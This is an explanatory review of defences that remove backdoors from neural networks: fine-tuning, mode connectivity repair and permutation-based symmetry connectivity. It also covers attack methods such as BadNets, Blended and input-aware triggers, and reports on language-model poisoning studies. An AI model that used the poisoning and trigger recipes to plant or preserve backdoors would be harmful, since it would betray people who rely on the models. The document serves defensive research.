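# Removing backdoors from neural networks by connecting models and by distillation

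## Backdoors and the problem of removing them after training

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that makes the model give an output chosen by an attacker when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally and scores about as well as a clean model on an ordinary test set. For example, a traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor might read other signs correctly but identify a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign.

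Attackers have a chance to plant backdoors because few people train a network from scratch on data they collected themselves. Most take data from the public web, pay someone else to do the training, or download a finished model and adapt it. Very little tampering can be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included poisoned documents. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Finished models can also be poisoned. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, describe how poisoned datasets and model files can lead a coding agent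 to run an attacker's code. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that the platforms that distribute models share no standard procedure for verifying the models' integrity.

### How a backdoor gets in

An image classifier uses millions of numbers, called weights, to compute a score for each class from a picture. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels, averaged over the training examples. Someone who can alter those examples can therefore change which answers produce a low loss.

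Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, demonstrated this on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. They picked a random share of the training images, copied them, lit up a pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a false label and added them to the training set. In symbols, following Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, the triggered image is

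x̂ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m,

where x is the original, p the pattern, m a mask that equals 1 in the corner and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Training then ran much as usual. The corner of an ordinary MNIST digit is always dark, so a bright patch there is a perfectly reliable clue to the false label, and the network picks it up along with the shapes of the digits. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over an honest network, and no more than 0.09% of triggered digits escaped the false label. A customer who tests such a network on clean images has no way to notice.

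The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered. An attacker who runs the training, rather than only supplying data, can also change the loss function and the training settings, or set weights by hand, as long as the finished model passes the customer's accuracy check.

Tests of repair methods repeatedly use the same few attacks. The attack just described, a fixed patch with false labels, is now called BadNets. The Blended attack, introduced in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), mixes a whole picture k, such as a cartoon, faintly into the image x, producing αk + (1 − α)x with a small α. With a training set of about 600,000 face images, 115 poisoned images were enough to make the attack work more than 80% of the time.

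False labels can give an attack away, since a person who looks through the data may spot a frog labelled "bird". The SIG attack of Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, avoids false labels by adding a faint ramp or wave of brightness to images that already belong to the target class. However, it needs many altered images, and on MNIST it weakened quickly once fewer than 20% of the target class carried the signal. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) explain why in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. A network that can recognise a bird by its shape has little need to rely on a patch as well. Their clean-label attack therefore slightly distorts the target-class images to make them hard to classify, then adds the patch.

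The two remaining attacks give every image its own trigger. SSBA, from *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), uses a second network to hide a short text string in each image as invisible noise. Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack requires control of the training run because it trains a generator network jointly with the classifier. The generator produces a trigger for each image that fails on other images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the matching trigger worked 99.3% of the time, while images with another image's trigger were still classified correctly 88.2% of the time. Neither attack leaves the single pattern common to all poisoned inputs that some defences look for.

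### What the defender has, and how to score a repair

The defender has a suspect model and a clean set, which is a small collection of examples she trusts. She does not know the trigger or the target label, and may not know whether the model has a backdoor. Researchers commonly assume she has 5% of the original training data, which for CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images. That is too few to train an accurate model from scratch. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a new network trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images reached 50% accuracy, while fine-tuning the suspect model on the same images gave 84%. The defender therefore needs to remove the backdoor while keeping most of what the suspect model has learned.

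Nearly every study reports two numbers. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's target output. Turner and colleagues define it over inputs whose true class is not already the target:

ASR = Pr[ f(x̂) = y_target | y ≠ y_target ].

The attack success rate (ASR) excludes images that belong to the target class. If it included them, a perfect, untampered classifier would score 10% on a dataset with ten equally common classes, just by labelling those images correctly.

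A poor classifier can have a low ASR by accident. One that labels every image a truck has an ASR of zero unless truck is the target. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a network trained from scratch on 50 CIFAR-10 images had an ASR of 2.1% and a clean accuracy of 20%. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) reports tests in which a defence called CLP suppressed a backdoor but left the model too degraded to use.

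Clean accuracy catches these cases, but it misses a model that handles clean inputs well and gives triggered inputs a wrong label other than the target. Suppose that of 100 triggered images, the model assigns 5 to the target class, 60 to their true class and 35 to other classes. The attack success rate (ASR) is only 5%, but the model still mislabels another 35% of the images. Accuracy on triggered inputs, measured against their true labels, reveals these errors. They would satisfy an attacker who only wants the system to fail, so a repair is convincing only if it does well on clean accuracy, ASR and accuracy on triggered inputs.

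### Fine-tuning, the baseline

The obvious repair is to fine-tune the suspect model, which means continuing to train it on the clean set. Every other method has to improve on this baseline.

Fine-tuning on clean data is a weak defense against backdoors because each step changes the weights to lower the loss on examples that don't contain the trigger. For example, a neuron with activation a may feed the next layer through a weight v. The gradient for v is the product of a and the error signal at the next layer. If the neuron responds only to the trigger, then a = 0 on every clean image, so the gradient is zero and v keeps the value it had after the attacker's training. With the common ReLU activation, which outputs zero for any negative input, the weights leading into the neuron get no gradient either.

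In the last convolutional layer of their American traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of similar neurons that fired only when the sticker was present. They then retrained the final layers on clean Swedish signs, as a user might. The same neurons still fired at the sticker, and accuracy fell from 74.9% on clean signs to 61.6% on signs with the sticker, compared with a drop from 72.7% to 70.2% for a network without the backdoor. This was a mild test because the retraining left the convolutional layers unchanged.

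When a backdoor shares neurons with ordinary features, which Li, Li and colleagues think is likelier for complicated triggers, fine-tuning does change the relevant weights. But it changes them to fit clean images, and any damage to the backdoor is a side effect, so one would expect erratic results. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) used 5% of the clean training data to fine-tune models carrying six different attacks. Average ASR dropped from 99% to 37% and clean accuracy fell by about 3 points, but the final ASR ranged from 9% for SIG to 75% for the clean-label attack. Li, Lyu and colleagues suspect that luck helped in some cases, because the black borders that routine image augmentation adds may resemble a black-and-white patch. The model would then sometimes have trained on something close to the trigger with the right label.

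Zhao and colleagues' results vary just as much for a single attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was below 3% for every size of clean set. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and with a different network, it was 14% with 2,500 clean images, 7% with 1,000, 29% with 500 and 63% with 250. A defender who cannot generate the trigger cannot measure this rate, so she cannot tell how well fine-tuning has worked.

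Backdoors also persist in language models. When Souly and colleagues continued to train a backdoored 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, ASR declined only slowly, by amounts that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), reports a harsher test by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic. They poisoned 0.1% of a 4-billion-parameter model's initial training text, then turned the model into a command-line agent with clean fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. For 92.7% of triggered prompts, at least one of 32 sampled answers still contained the attacker's command. The rate for a single answer may be much lower.

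### The loss landscape

The loss landscape helps explain why fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor. Each possible setting of the weights is a point in a space with millions of dimensions, and the loss is the height at that point. Training moves the weights downhill. A loss basin is a region in which the straight line between any two good models stays at low loss. If weight settings w_A and w_B are in the same basin, every mixture (1 − t)w_A + t·w_B, with t between 0 and 1, also works well. Two networks trained from different random starting points usually lie in different basins, and the loss rises steeply somewhere along the straight line between them.

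A backdoored model has low loss both on clean inputs and on triggered inputs scored against the attacker's label. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes removal as finding weights for which the triggered loss is high and the clean loss stays low. The defender can compute only the clean loss. Fine-tuning starts where that loss is already small, so the gradients are small too, and the weights tend to settle a short distance away in the same basin. The defender also can't tell from the clean loss whether the triggered loss has risen.

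### Distillation and temperature

In knowledge distillation, a student model learns to match the outputs or internal activations of a teacher model, rather than training only on labels. Researchers first used it to compress one or more large networks into a small one. Matching outputs is useful because they contain more information than the teacher's top answer. For example, if the teacher gives a photograph 94% "cat" and 5% "dog", those probabilities carry some information about how the two classes resemble each other.

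A temperature T controls how much of this the student gets. If the teacher's raw scores, or logits, are z_1, …, z_K, the softened probabilities are

p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Take three classes with logits 4, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, and the student learns little beyond the winning class. At T = 4 they become 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20. The order is the same, but the gap between second and third place is now large enough to influence training. The standard loss for the student combines this with the ordinary labels:

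L = (1 − λ) · CE(y, p^student(1)) + λ · T² · KL(p^teacher(T) ‖ p^student(T)).

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss against the true label y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. Softening shrinks the gradient of the second term roughly in proportion to 1/T², so the factor T² compensates. Without it, the teacher would have little influence on training at high temperatures.

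The teacher term rewards agreement only on the inputs that the defender feeds to both networks, so distillation on clean images can miss the backdoor just as fine-tuning on them can, unless the comparison includes information that the labels lack. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) compares internal activations. It fine-tunes the backdoored model as a student to match the attention maps of a fine-tuned teacher, which summarize the image positions a layer responds to. Other methods train a new student under a teacher that may itself be poisoned. Instead of using a teacher, a defender can search the loss landscape for better weights. A curved path of low-loss weights often connects separately trained networks even when the straight line between them passes through high loss, a finding called mode connectivity. Mode connectivity repair (MCR) uses the clean set to train such a path between two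 suspect models and keeps a model from somewhere along it.

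## Training a path between two backdoored models

### Low-loss paths between trained networks

Until 2018, researchers usually pictured separately trained networks as lying in separate valleys of the loss surface, because the loss rises steeply along the straight line between them. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018), Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues trained two copies of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. Each copy misclassified about 7% of the test images, but in the middle of the straight line between their weights, the error reached 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

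On a curved path about one and a half times as long as the straight line, the test error never rose above 7.01%, the error of the worse endpoint. Similar curves also connected networks of several other kinds. The existence of such low-error paths is called mode connectivity.

Such a path could in principle connect networks that all compute the same function. In a network with ReLU activations, for example, doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights leaves every output unchanged. To check for this, Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of pairs of networks, which reduces errors only if the two make different mistakes. They used a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. Averaging an endpoint with the network at t = 0.4 worked as well as averaging the two endpoints. The networks along the curve therefore behave differently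 from one another, which is necessary for removing a backdoor.

More than one such curve connects the same two endpoints, so the path a defender gets depends on how she trains it. When Garipov and colleagues trained two bent paths with different random seeds, the bends ended up 29.6 units apart, while the endpoints were 50 units apart.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) independently found the same thing in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, using a method from molecular physics. They placed a chain of intermediate weight settings between two trained networks and moved each one to reduce its loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so that none could slide towards an end. Where the loss between two neighbours was still too high, they added more settings. For deep networks, the test error along the finished path was at most 0.5 percentage points above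 that of the endpoints on CIFAR-10, and 2.2 points on CIFAR-100. Small, shallow networks had higher barriers.

Their explanation is that large networks have spare capacity. In their example, a tiny network has two hidden neurons that do different jobs. Swapping the jobs gives an equally good network, but any gradual change from one arrangement to the other causes errors along the way. Adding a third neuron allows the swap without errors. The third neuron does the second's job while the second changes to do the first's, and then the first takes over the second's original job from the third.

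Mode connectivity remains an empirical finding. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports low-loss paths between small transformers and cites earlier work that extended the finding to transformers. However, *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes a constructed problem in which no zero-loss path connects the solutions from two different training algorithms.

### The repair, step by step

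Zhao and colleagues used only clean images to train a path between two backdoored models. They called the method path connection, but later papers, including one by Peng and colleagues, call it MCR.

The defender starts with two suspect models of the same architecture, with weights w₁ and w₂, and keeps both fixed. She joins them with a quadratic Bézier curve:

φ_θ(t) = (1 − t)² w₁ + 2t(1 − t) θ + t² w₂, with 0 ≤ t ≤ 1.

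The bend θ is a third full set of weights, and it is the only part that she trains. The curve starts at w₁, leans towards θ without normally passing through it, and ends at w₂. She chooses θ to minimise the average loss along the path:

L(θ) = E_{t ∼ U(0,1)} [ ℓ(φ_θ(t)) ].

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss on the clean set, and U(0,1) means every t between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Computing this average exactly would require testing every network on the curve, so each training step draws one random t, mixes the three sets of weights in the proportions for that t, and runs a batch of clean images through the resulting network. The gradient for θ is the ordinary gradient for that network's weights multiplied by 2t(1 − t). This factor is 0.5 in the middle of the path, 0.18 at t = 0.1 and zero at the ends, so networks near the middle have the most influence on the bend. Garipov and colleagues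 found that a pass through the data usually took less than 50% longer than in ordinary training.

After training, the defender picks a value of t, computes the weights at that point and discards the rest of the path. If the network uses batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages collected during training, she also has to run the data through the network once more to collect those averages for the chosen t.

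At t = 0.1 the three coefficients are 0.9² = 0.81, 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 and 0.1² = 0.01. Suppose that a particular weight is 0.50 in the first model, 0.10 in the bend and −0.20 in the second model. Its value in the repaired model is 0.405 + 0.018 − 0.002 = 0.421. The formula can also be rearranged as

φ_θ(0.1) = w₁ + 0.18(θ − w₁) + 0.01(w₂ − w₁),

which describes a step from the first backdoored model, 18% of the way to the bend, plus a very small step towards the second. The second model contributes almost nothing directly. It matters mainly because the bend has to give low loss along the whole route to it.

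Training a path can also avoid the small gradients that keep fine-tuning close to its starting point. If the bend starts halfway between the endpoints, the curve is initially a straight line, and the models near its middle perform very poorly. The gradients there are large and can move the bend far from where it started. Because the training images are clean, the loss in that region favors recovering ordinary features but not responding to the trigger. This is a plausible reason for the backdoor to disappear, but as with fine-tuning, its removal isn't guaranteed.

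Networks close to an endpoint of the path are the most accurate but also the most likely to retain the backdoor. In Zhao and colleagues' trials with untampered VGG models, accuracy was usually lowest near t = 0.5, where it dropped by up to 5 points with 2,500 clean images and up to 10 points with 1,000. Choosing t is a weak point of the method because the defender can judge only from clean accuracy.

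### The original tests

Zhao and colleagues tested the repair on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using a 16-layer VGG network and a 26-layer ResNet on each. They used the BadNets attack, with a white block as the trigger, class 1 as the target and a poisoning rate of 10%, and trained both endpoints on the same poisoned data. They took a clean set of between 50 and 2,500 images from the standard test set and measured the results on 5,000 other test images. Path training and fine-tuning each ran for 100 passes through the clean set.

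Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by ASR. The pruning baseline removed the convolutional filters that appeared to matter least, then retrained the network on the clean set.

| Dataset and network | Clean images | MCR | Fine-tuning | Pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, VGG (t = 0.1) | 2,500 | 88% / 1.1% | 84% / 1.5% | 88% / 43% |
| | 250 | 77% / 3.3% | 74% / 1.9% | 82% / 79% |
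| | 50 | 63% / 2.5% | 46% / 2.8% | 81% / 82% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet (t = 0.2) | 2,500 | 87% / 0.6% | 85% / 0.7% | 85% / 37% |
| | 250 | 77% / 2.3% | 83% / 20% | 79% / 86% |
| | 50 | 67% / 5.3% | 72% / 18% | 77% / 88% |
| SVHN, ResNet (t = 0.2) | 2,500 | 96% / 2.5% | 96% / 14% | 96% / 80% |
| | 250 | 89% / 4.3% | 89% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| | 50 | 82% / 16% | 76% / 60% | 89% / 94% |
| SVHN, VGG (t = 0.7) | 2,500 | 95% / 2% | 93% / 11% | 94% / 75% |
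| | 250 | 87% / 9% | 89% / 30% | 89% / 86% |
| | 50 | 75% / 22% | 77% / 61% | 86% / 91% |

On CIFAR-10 with VGG, the endpoints had clean accuracies of 85% and 87% and ASRs of 99.9% and 98%. With 2,500 clean images, the model at t = 0.1 reached 88% clean accuracy, the same as a VGG network trained on unpoisoned data, and its ASR was only 1.1%, even though its weights are 81% those of a backdoored model. Fine-tuning also removed this backdoor, and with 250 or 500 images it left a slightly lower ASR than MCR did. The advantage of MCR here was higher clean accuracy, by 4 points with 2,500 images and 17 points with 50.

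The evidence for the method is much stronger on SVHN. With ResNet and 250 clean images, both repairs kept clean accuracy at 89%, but the attack success rate was 4.3% after MCR and 63% after fine-tuning.

Zhao and colleagues claim that path connection consistently keeps higher clean accuracy, but in their appendix, fine-tuning a ResNet on CIFAR-10 gave better clean accuracy at every clean-set size below 2,500, though it also left an attack success rate of 9% to 20%. With only 50 clean SVHN images, path connection left 16% of triggered inputs classified as the target class in one network and 22% in the other.

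The other baselines did worse. Pruning kept the network accurate but left most of the backdoor in place unless the clean set was large. Training from scratch gave a low ASR but poor accuracy. Adding random noise to the weights of the CIFAR-10 VGG endpoints reduced clean accuracy to 21% and 24% but left ASR above 90%.

The fine-tuning results depend heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a rate of 0.01 kept more clean accuracy than MCR but left ASR at about 40%. A rate of 0.05 lowered ASR faster but also lost more accuracy. Someone who knew the trigger could tune the learning rate, but a defender doesn't know it. Path training seems less sensitive to this setting. Zhao and colleagues trained ten paths for each clean-set size on CIFAR-10 with ResNet, varying the starting bend and using learning rates from 0.005 to 0.02. Mean ASR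 was at most 3.2% at every position they reported. These repeats varied the path training but not the backdoor, so they give little evidence of how results would change with a different backdoor.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the error on triggered images. Away from the endpoints of the path, it roughly followed the error on clean images, so the repaired models were mostly recognising what the pictures showed.

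The path also reduced the backdoor in three other tests. In one, the trigger made the model assign each image to the next class instead of assigning every image to class 1. In another, one endpoint model was trained with 30% of its data poisoned and the other with 10%. The third test used CIFAR-100.

All of these attacks used a visible patch that looked the same in every image. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, lists fixed triggers and small, easy datasets among the common weaknesses in how researchers test these defences. The 2020 experiments, which introduced the method, have both weaknesses. They show that the method can work, but not how well it works against triggers that vary from image to image.

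### Two attempts to explain the result

Zhao and colleagues offered two analyses of why the repair works. For the first, they made 1,000 noisy copies of one backdoored endpoint by adding to each weight a random number whose typical size equaled the difference between the two endpoints. The copies generally had low clean accuracy and high ASR, so Zhao and colleagues concluded that a defender is unlikely to find a repaired model by chance.

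That conclusion is reasonable, but random noise is a weak baseline, because almost any random change of this size to all of a network's millions of weights will break it. The experiment shows that a repair needs training on clean images. Testing whether it also needs a path would require comparing the model at t = 0.1 with a model moved equally far from the endpoint by some other kind of training on clean images.

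The high ASR of the noisy models also doesn't establish that they still detect the trigger. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet, noise reduced clean accuracy to between 10% and 12% while ASR stayed at 95% or more. A network that gives every image the target label would have 10% clean accuracy and 100% ASR.

The second analysis used input gradients, which measure how the loss changes when the pixels of an image change slightly. For a nearby image x, the loss of the network at position t is approximately

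ℓ(x | w_t) ≈ ℓ(x_i | w_t) + ∇ₓℓ(x_i | w_t)ᵀ (x − x_i),

where x_i is the original image and w_t is short for φ_θ(t). If the first term on the right is the same for two networks and their gradients are similar, they should behave alike near x_i. Zhao and colleagues compared gradients using the distance m = |s − 1|/2, where s is the cosine of the angle between them. The distance is 0 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposed.

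The gradients of networks on the path were closer to those of the nearer endpoint for clean images than for triggered images. Zhao and colleagues take this to explain how the path can preserve ordinary behaviour while neutralising the backdoor.

However, the argument assumes that the first term stays constant along the path. This is roughly true for clean images, because the defender trained the path to keep their loss low. It can't be true for triggered images if the repair succeeds, because the loss against the attacker's label has to rise as the backdoor disappears. The gradient comparison is better read as another measure of how differently the models now treat triggered images. It doesn't explain why training on clean images should have that effect.

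### When there is only one suspect model

A defender often has only one model. Zhao and colleagues propose that she create the second endpoint by fine-tuning a copy of the suspect model on clean images, then train a path from the original to the copy.

One test on CIFAR-10 used a VGG network and a copy of it fine-tuned on 2,000 images for 100 passes. When the path between them was trained on 250 images, the attack failed on every triggered image by t = 0.25 along the path.

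This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the trigger no longer worked on the fine-tuned copy either. The defender could have used that copy without training a path, and Zhao and colleagues describe it as more accurate on clean images than the model at t = 0.25. The one-model version would be most useful in cases like SVHN, where fine-tuning left much of the backdoor in place. Both endpoints would then still carry the backdoor, and one would be a fine-tuned copy of the other rather than an independently trained network. The CIFAR-10 test does not show whether a path between two such models would help.

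### An attacker who expects the repair

In the final test, the attacker knows that the defender will train a path and which loss she will use, but he can't see or alter her clean set.

The attacker first trains two backdoored models separately. He then trains a path between them on poisoned data, adjusting the endpoints as well as the bend, until every model along the path is backdoored. On CIFAR-10 with VGG, the attack failed on fewer than 5% of test images at every point on the path. The attacker releases only the two endpoints, and the defender trains a new path between them with her clean images.

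The attack made the repair harder but did not defeat it. Most models between t = 0.1 and t = 0.9 had resisted the ordinary backdoor's trigger, but under this attack the repaired range narrowed to about t = 0.25 to 0.75. A defender who reused t = 0.1, which had worked well before, would probably have kept a model with a working backdoor. At t = 0.27, with 2,500 clean images, the model had 90% clean accuracy and 3.8% ASR, slightly better than the 88% and 4.1% from fine-tuning.

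This attacker prepared a backdoored path and released its endpoints, but the defender could still train a different path between them. A stronger attacker could imitate the defender's repair on his own clean images, check whether the backdoor survived, and adjust the endpoints until it did. Zhao and colleagues didn't test that strategy.

The attacker's path is also relevant to why MCR works. He trained it on data that was 90% clean, so the models along it presumably classified clean images well. If so, the same two endpoints could be joined by a path that kept the backdoor throughout or by one that lost it over most of its length, and either would satisfy the defender's training objective. Her training happened to reach the second kind in these experiments, but in later tests the backdoors from some attacks survived along the path.

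## Why a path can keep the backdoor, and how reordering neurons helps

### Backdoors that survive along the path

Nguyen and Tran reported a failure of MCR in the same year the method appeared. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against their input-aware attack, which gives every image its own trigger. Along a path between two tampered models, they measured how often clean images received a wrong label and how often triggered images escaped the target label. A good repair keeps the first rate low and pushes the second towards 100%. In this test the two rates never differed by more than 20 percentage points, a gap reached with 2,500 clean images at t = 0.5. If the model misclassified 15% of clean images at that point, for example, the trigger would still work on at least about 65% of images.

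The attack's design may explain this. The classifier learns to ignore a trigger that belongs to another image, so it has to compare the trigger with the rest of the image. That comparison probably uses some of the same features as ordinary recognition, and training on clean images would tend to preserve those features.

Peng and colleagues later tested MCR against a much wider range of attacks. Their main CIFAR-10 tests used PreAct-ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, with a clean set of 5% of the training data and the model at t = 0.4 on the path. With a poisoning rate of 5%, MCR left an ASR of 99.01% for Blended, 92.06% for SSBA and 95.49% for the input-aware attack. Clean accuracy hardly changed, falling from 93.66% to 93.23% in the Blended test. On ImageNet100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, a clean-label attack with 1% poisoning got stronger, working on 33% of triggered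 images before the repair and 77% afterwards.

MCR's failures are hard to predict from these results. The input-aware backdoor that survived in PreAct-ResNet18 fell to 5.4% in a 19-layer VGG network and to 1.4% in Inception-v3, another standard image classifier. The order was reversed for BadNets, with 7.6% in PreAct-ResNet18, 55% in VGG and 70% in Inception-v3.

### A path that stays in one basin

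Peng and colleagues attribute the backdoor's survival to the path's endpoints. They describe MCR as training a path from the backdoored model to a slightly fine-tuned copy of it. If both models lie in the same loss basin, the path can have low clean loss without leaving that basin, and the loss on triggered images, measured against the attacker's label, stays low too. In their plot for a model with an SSBA backdoor, the triggered loss remained low along the whole path.

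The formula for the path shows why this is likely. Let w be the backdoored model and w + δ the copy, where δ is the small change that fine-tuning made. The Bézier curve with bend θ becomes

φ_θ(t) = w + 2t(1 − t)(θ − w) + t²δ.

If the bend θ starts at the midpoint, w + δ/2, the curve is initially the straight line w + tδ, and every model on it is a slightly altered version of w. These models already classify clean images well, so training is unlikely to move θ far, just as fine-tuning is unlikely to move the weights far.

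Some of Peng and colleagues' other results fit this account. Against the SIG attack, MCR left an ASR of 95.8% when the poisoning rate was 5% but only 1.3% when it was 10%. Each class makes up 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, so at the higher rate every image of the target class carried the attacker's signal, and the model never saw a clean one. Its clean accuracy was only 84%, so it had a large error on the clean set that the path training could correct. The clean-label attack showed the same pattern, with an ASR of 12.8% at the higher rate and 99.9% at the lower one.

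A shared basin can't be the whole explanation, though. In the paper that introduced NAD, Li and colleagues ran MCR with the same backdoored model at both ends, trained the path for 100 passes through the clean set and kept the model at t = 0.3. With δ = 0 the formula reduces to

φ_θ(t) = w + 2t(1 − t)(θ − w),

so the "path" runs from w straight towards θ and back again. At t = 0.3 the model has gone 42% of the way to the bend. Two endpoints can't be closer than this, yet the repair cut the ASR to 4.7% for BadNets and 1.6% for SIG. It did much worse against Blended, at 64%, and against the clean-label attack, at 33%. Li and colleagues suspect that complicated noise in a trigger hinders the training of the path.

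They then replaced one endpoint with a fine-tuned copy. The ASR rose for all six attacks, from an average of 26% to 32%. For Blended it reached 71%, compared with 37% after fine-tuning alone, so a defender would have done better to use the fine-tuned model without the path. The amount of clean data mattered more than the choice between these endpoints. When Li and colleagues gave the defender 20% of the training set instead of 5%, MCR removed nearly all six backdoors.

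### Different endpoints, different tests

These results don't come from exact repeats of the original experiments. In their main 2020 tests, Zhao and colleagues joined two separately trained models. Li and colleagues used either the same model for both endpoints or a model and its fine-tuned copy. Peng and colleagues list the path position and training length they used for MCR, but not the second endpoint. They describe the method as joining a model to its fine-tuned copy, so they presumably tested it that way.

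The difference may be large. Against a BadNets backdoor in a VGG network, with 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, MCR left an ASR of 1.1% in Zhao and colleagues' test and 55% in Peng and colleagues', even though the later test took its model from nearer the middle of the path. The endpoints are the most obvious explanation, but the two tests also differed in poisoning rate, network depth and training settings, so the comparison can't show whether the endpoints caused the gap.

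The later studies show that MCR is unreliable for a defender who has only one model, which is the usual situation. None of them tested whether a path between two separately trained models would preserve a Blended or SSBA backdoor. The input-aware result gives some reason to think it might. That backdoor survived even though Nguyen and Tran call their endpoints "two tampered models", which suggests separate training. But they don't describe how they obtained the second model.

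A second training run would give the defender a more distant endpoint, but she may have neither the data nor the computing power for it. Peng and colleagues found a way to make a more distant endpoint from the model she already has.

### Permutation symmetry

The neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change what the network computes. This property is called permutation symmetry, or permutation invariance.

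A network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to show it. Writing relu(x) for the larger of x and 0, let the network compute

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x) = x.

The first neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, and the second neuron's are both −1. For x = 3, the first neuron outputs 3 and the second outputs 0, so the result is 3. For x = −3, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 3, which its outgoing weight turns into −3.

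Swapping the two neurons changes the incoming weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1), and the outgoing weights change in the same way. The function is now −relu(−x) + relu(x), which is still x. But the network halfway between the original and the swapped version has the average of their weights, which is zero everywhere, so it outputs 0 for every input.

At position t along the straight line, both pairs of weights equal (1 − 2t, −(1 − 2t)), so the network outputs (1 − 2t)²x. A quarter of the way along, it outputs x/4.

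A curved path does better, but in a network this small it can't be perfect. The first neuron's incoming weight has to go from 1 to −1, so it passes through zero, where only the other neuron responds to the input. A single ReLU neuron without a bias responds only to positive inputs or only to negative ones. Larger networks have spare neurons that can replace the ones whose weights are changing, as in Draxler and colleagues' example with a third neuron.

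For a network with several layers, a permutation matrix P_l describes the reordering of layer l. It has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The reordered weights are

W_l′ = P_l W_l P_{l−1}ᵀ.

P_l reorders the neurons of layer l, and P_{l−1}ᵀ reorders the layer's input weights to match the new order of the previous layer. The input and output layers keep their order. A single layer of 512 neurons has more than 10^1000 possible orderings, so every trained network has a vast number of duplicates elsewhere in the loss landscape that compute exactly the same function.

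This symmetry offers one explanation for why separately trained networks end up in different basins. Two networks may have learned similar features but stored them in different neurons, so that averaging their weights mixes unrelated features, as it did in the toy network. Neuron alignment tries to undo the mismatch. It runs the same images through networks A and B, records the activations x_{i,l} of each layer l for each image i, and looks for the reordering of B that brings the two closest together:

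P̂_l = argmin_P Σ_i ‖x^A_{i,l} − P x^B_{i,l}‖².

The Hungarian algorithm is a standard way to find the best one-to-one matching without trying every ordering. Peng and colleagues cite several studies in which loss stayed low along a straight line between networks aligned this way. They also cite a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that this holds for the solutions that ordinary training finds.

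### Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity

Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), the repair that Peng and colleagues propose, first uses alignment backwards. The defender copies the suspect model and looks for the reordering that makes the copy as different as possible from the original, neuron by neuron:

P′_l = argmax_P Σ_i ‖x_{i,l} − P x_{i,l}‖².

Reordering a list of activations doesn't change its length as a vector, so each term equals 2‖x_{i,l}‖² − 2x_{i,l}ᵀP x_{i,l}. To maximise the sum, the defender has to move neurons to positions where the original neurons respond to quite different images. In the toy network, the two neurons are never active together, so the best choice is to swap them.

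The misaligned copy gives the same output as the original for every input, including triggered ones, so its backdoor still works. Reordering the neurons only provides an endpoint far from the first one, in a different basin.

One round of TSC then goes as follows.

1. The defender misaligns a copy of the current model, using activations on the clean set.
2. She trains a Bézier path from the current model to the copy for 200 passes through the clean set and takes the model at t = 0.4.
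3. She realigns that model with the current one by ordinary neuron alignment, again on the clean set.
4. She trains a second path, from the current model to the realigned one, for another 200 passes, and again takes the model at t = 0.4.
5. She fine-tunes the result for five passes at a very low learning rate and uses it as the current model in the next round.

For ordinary classifiers, Peng and colleagues recommend three rounds.

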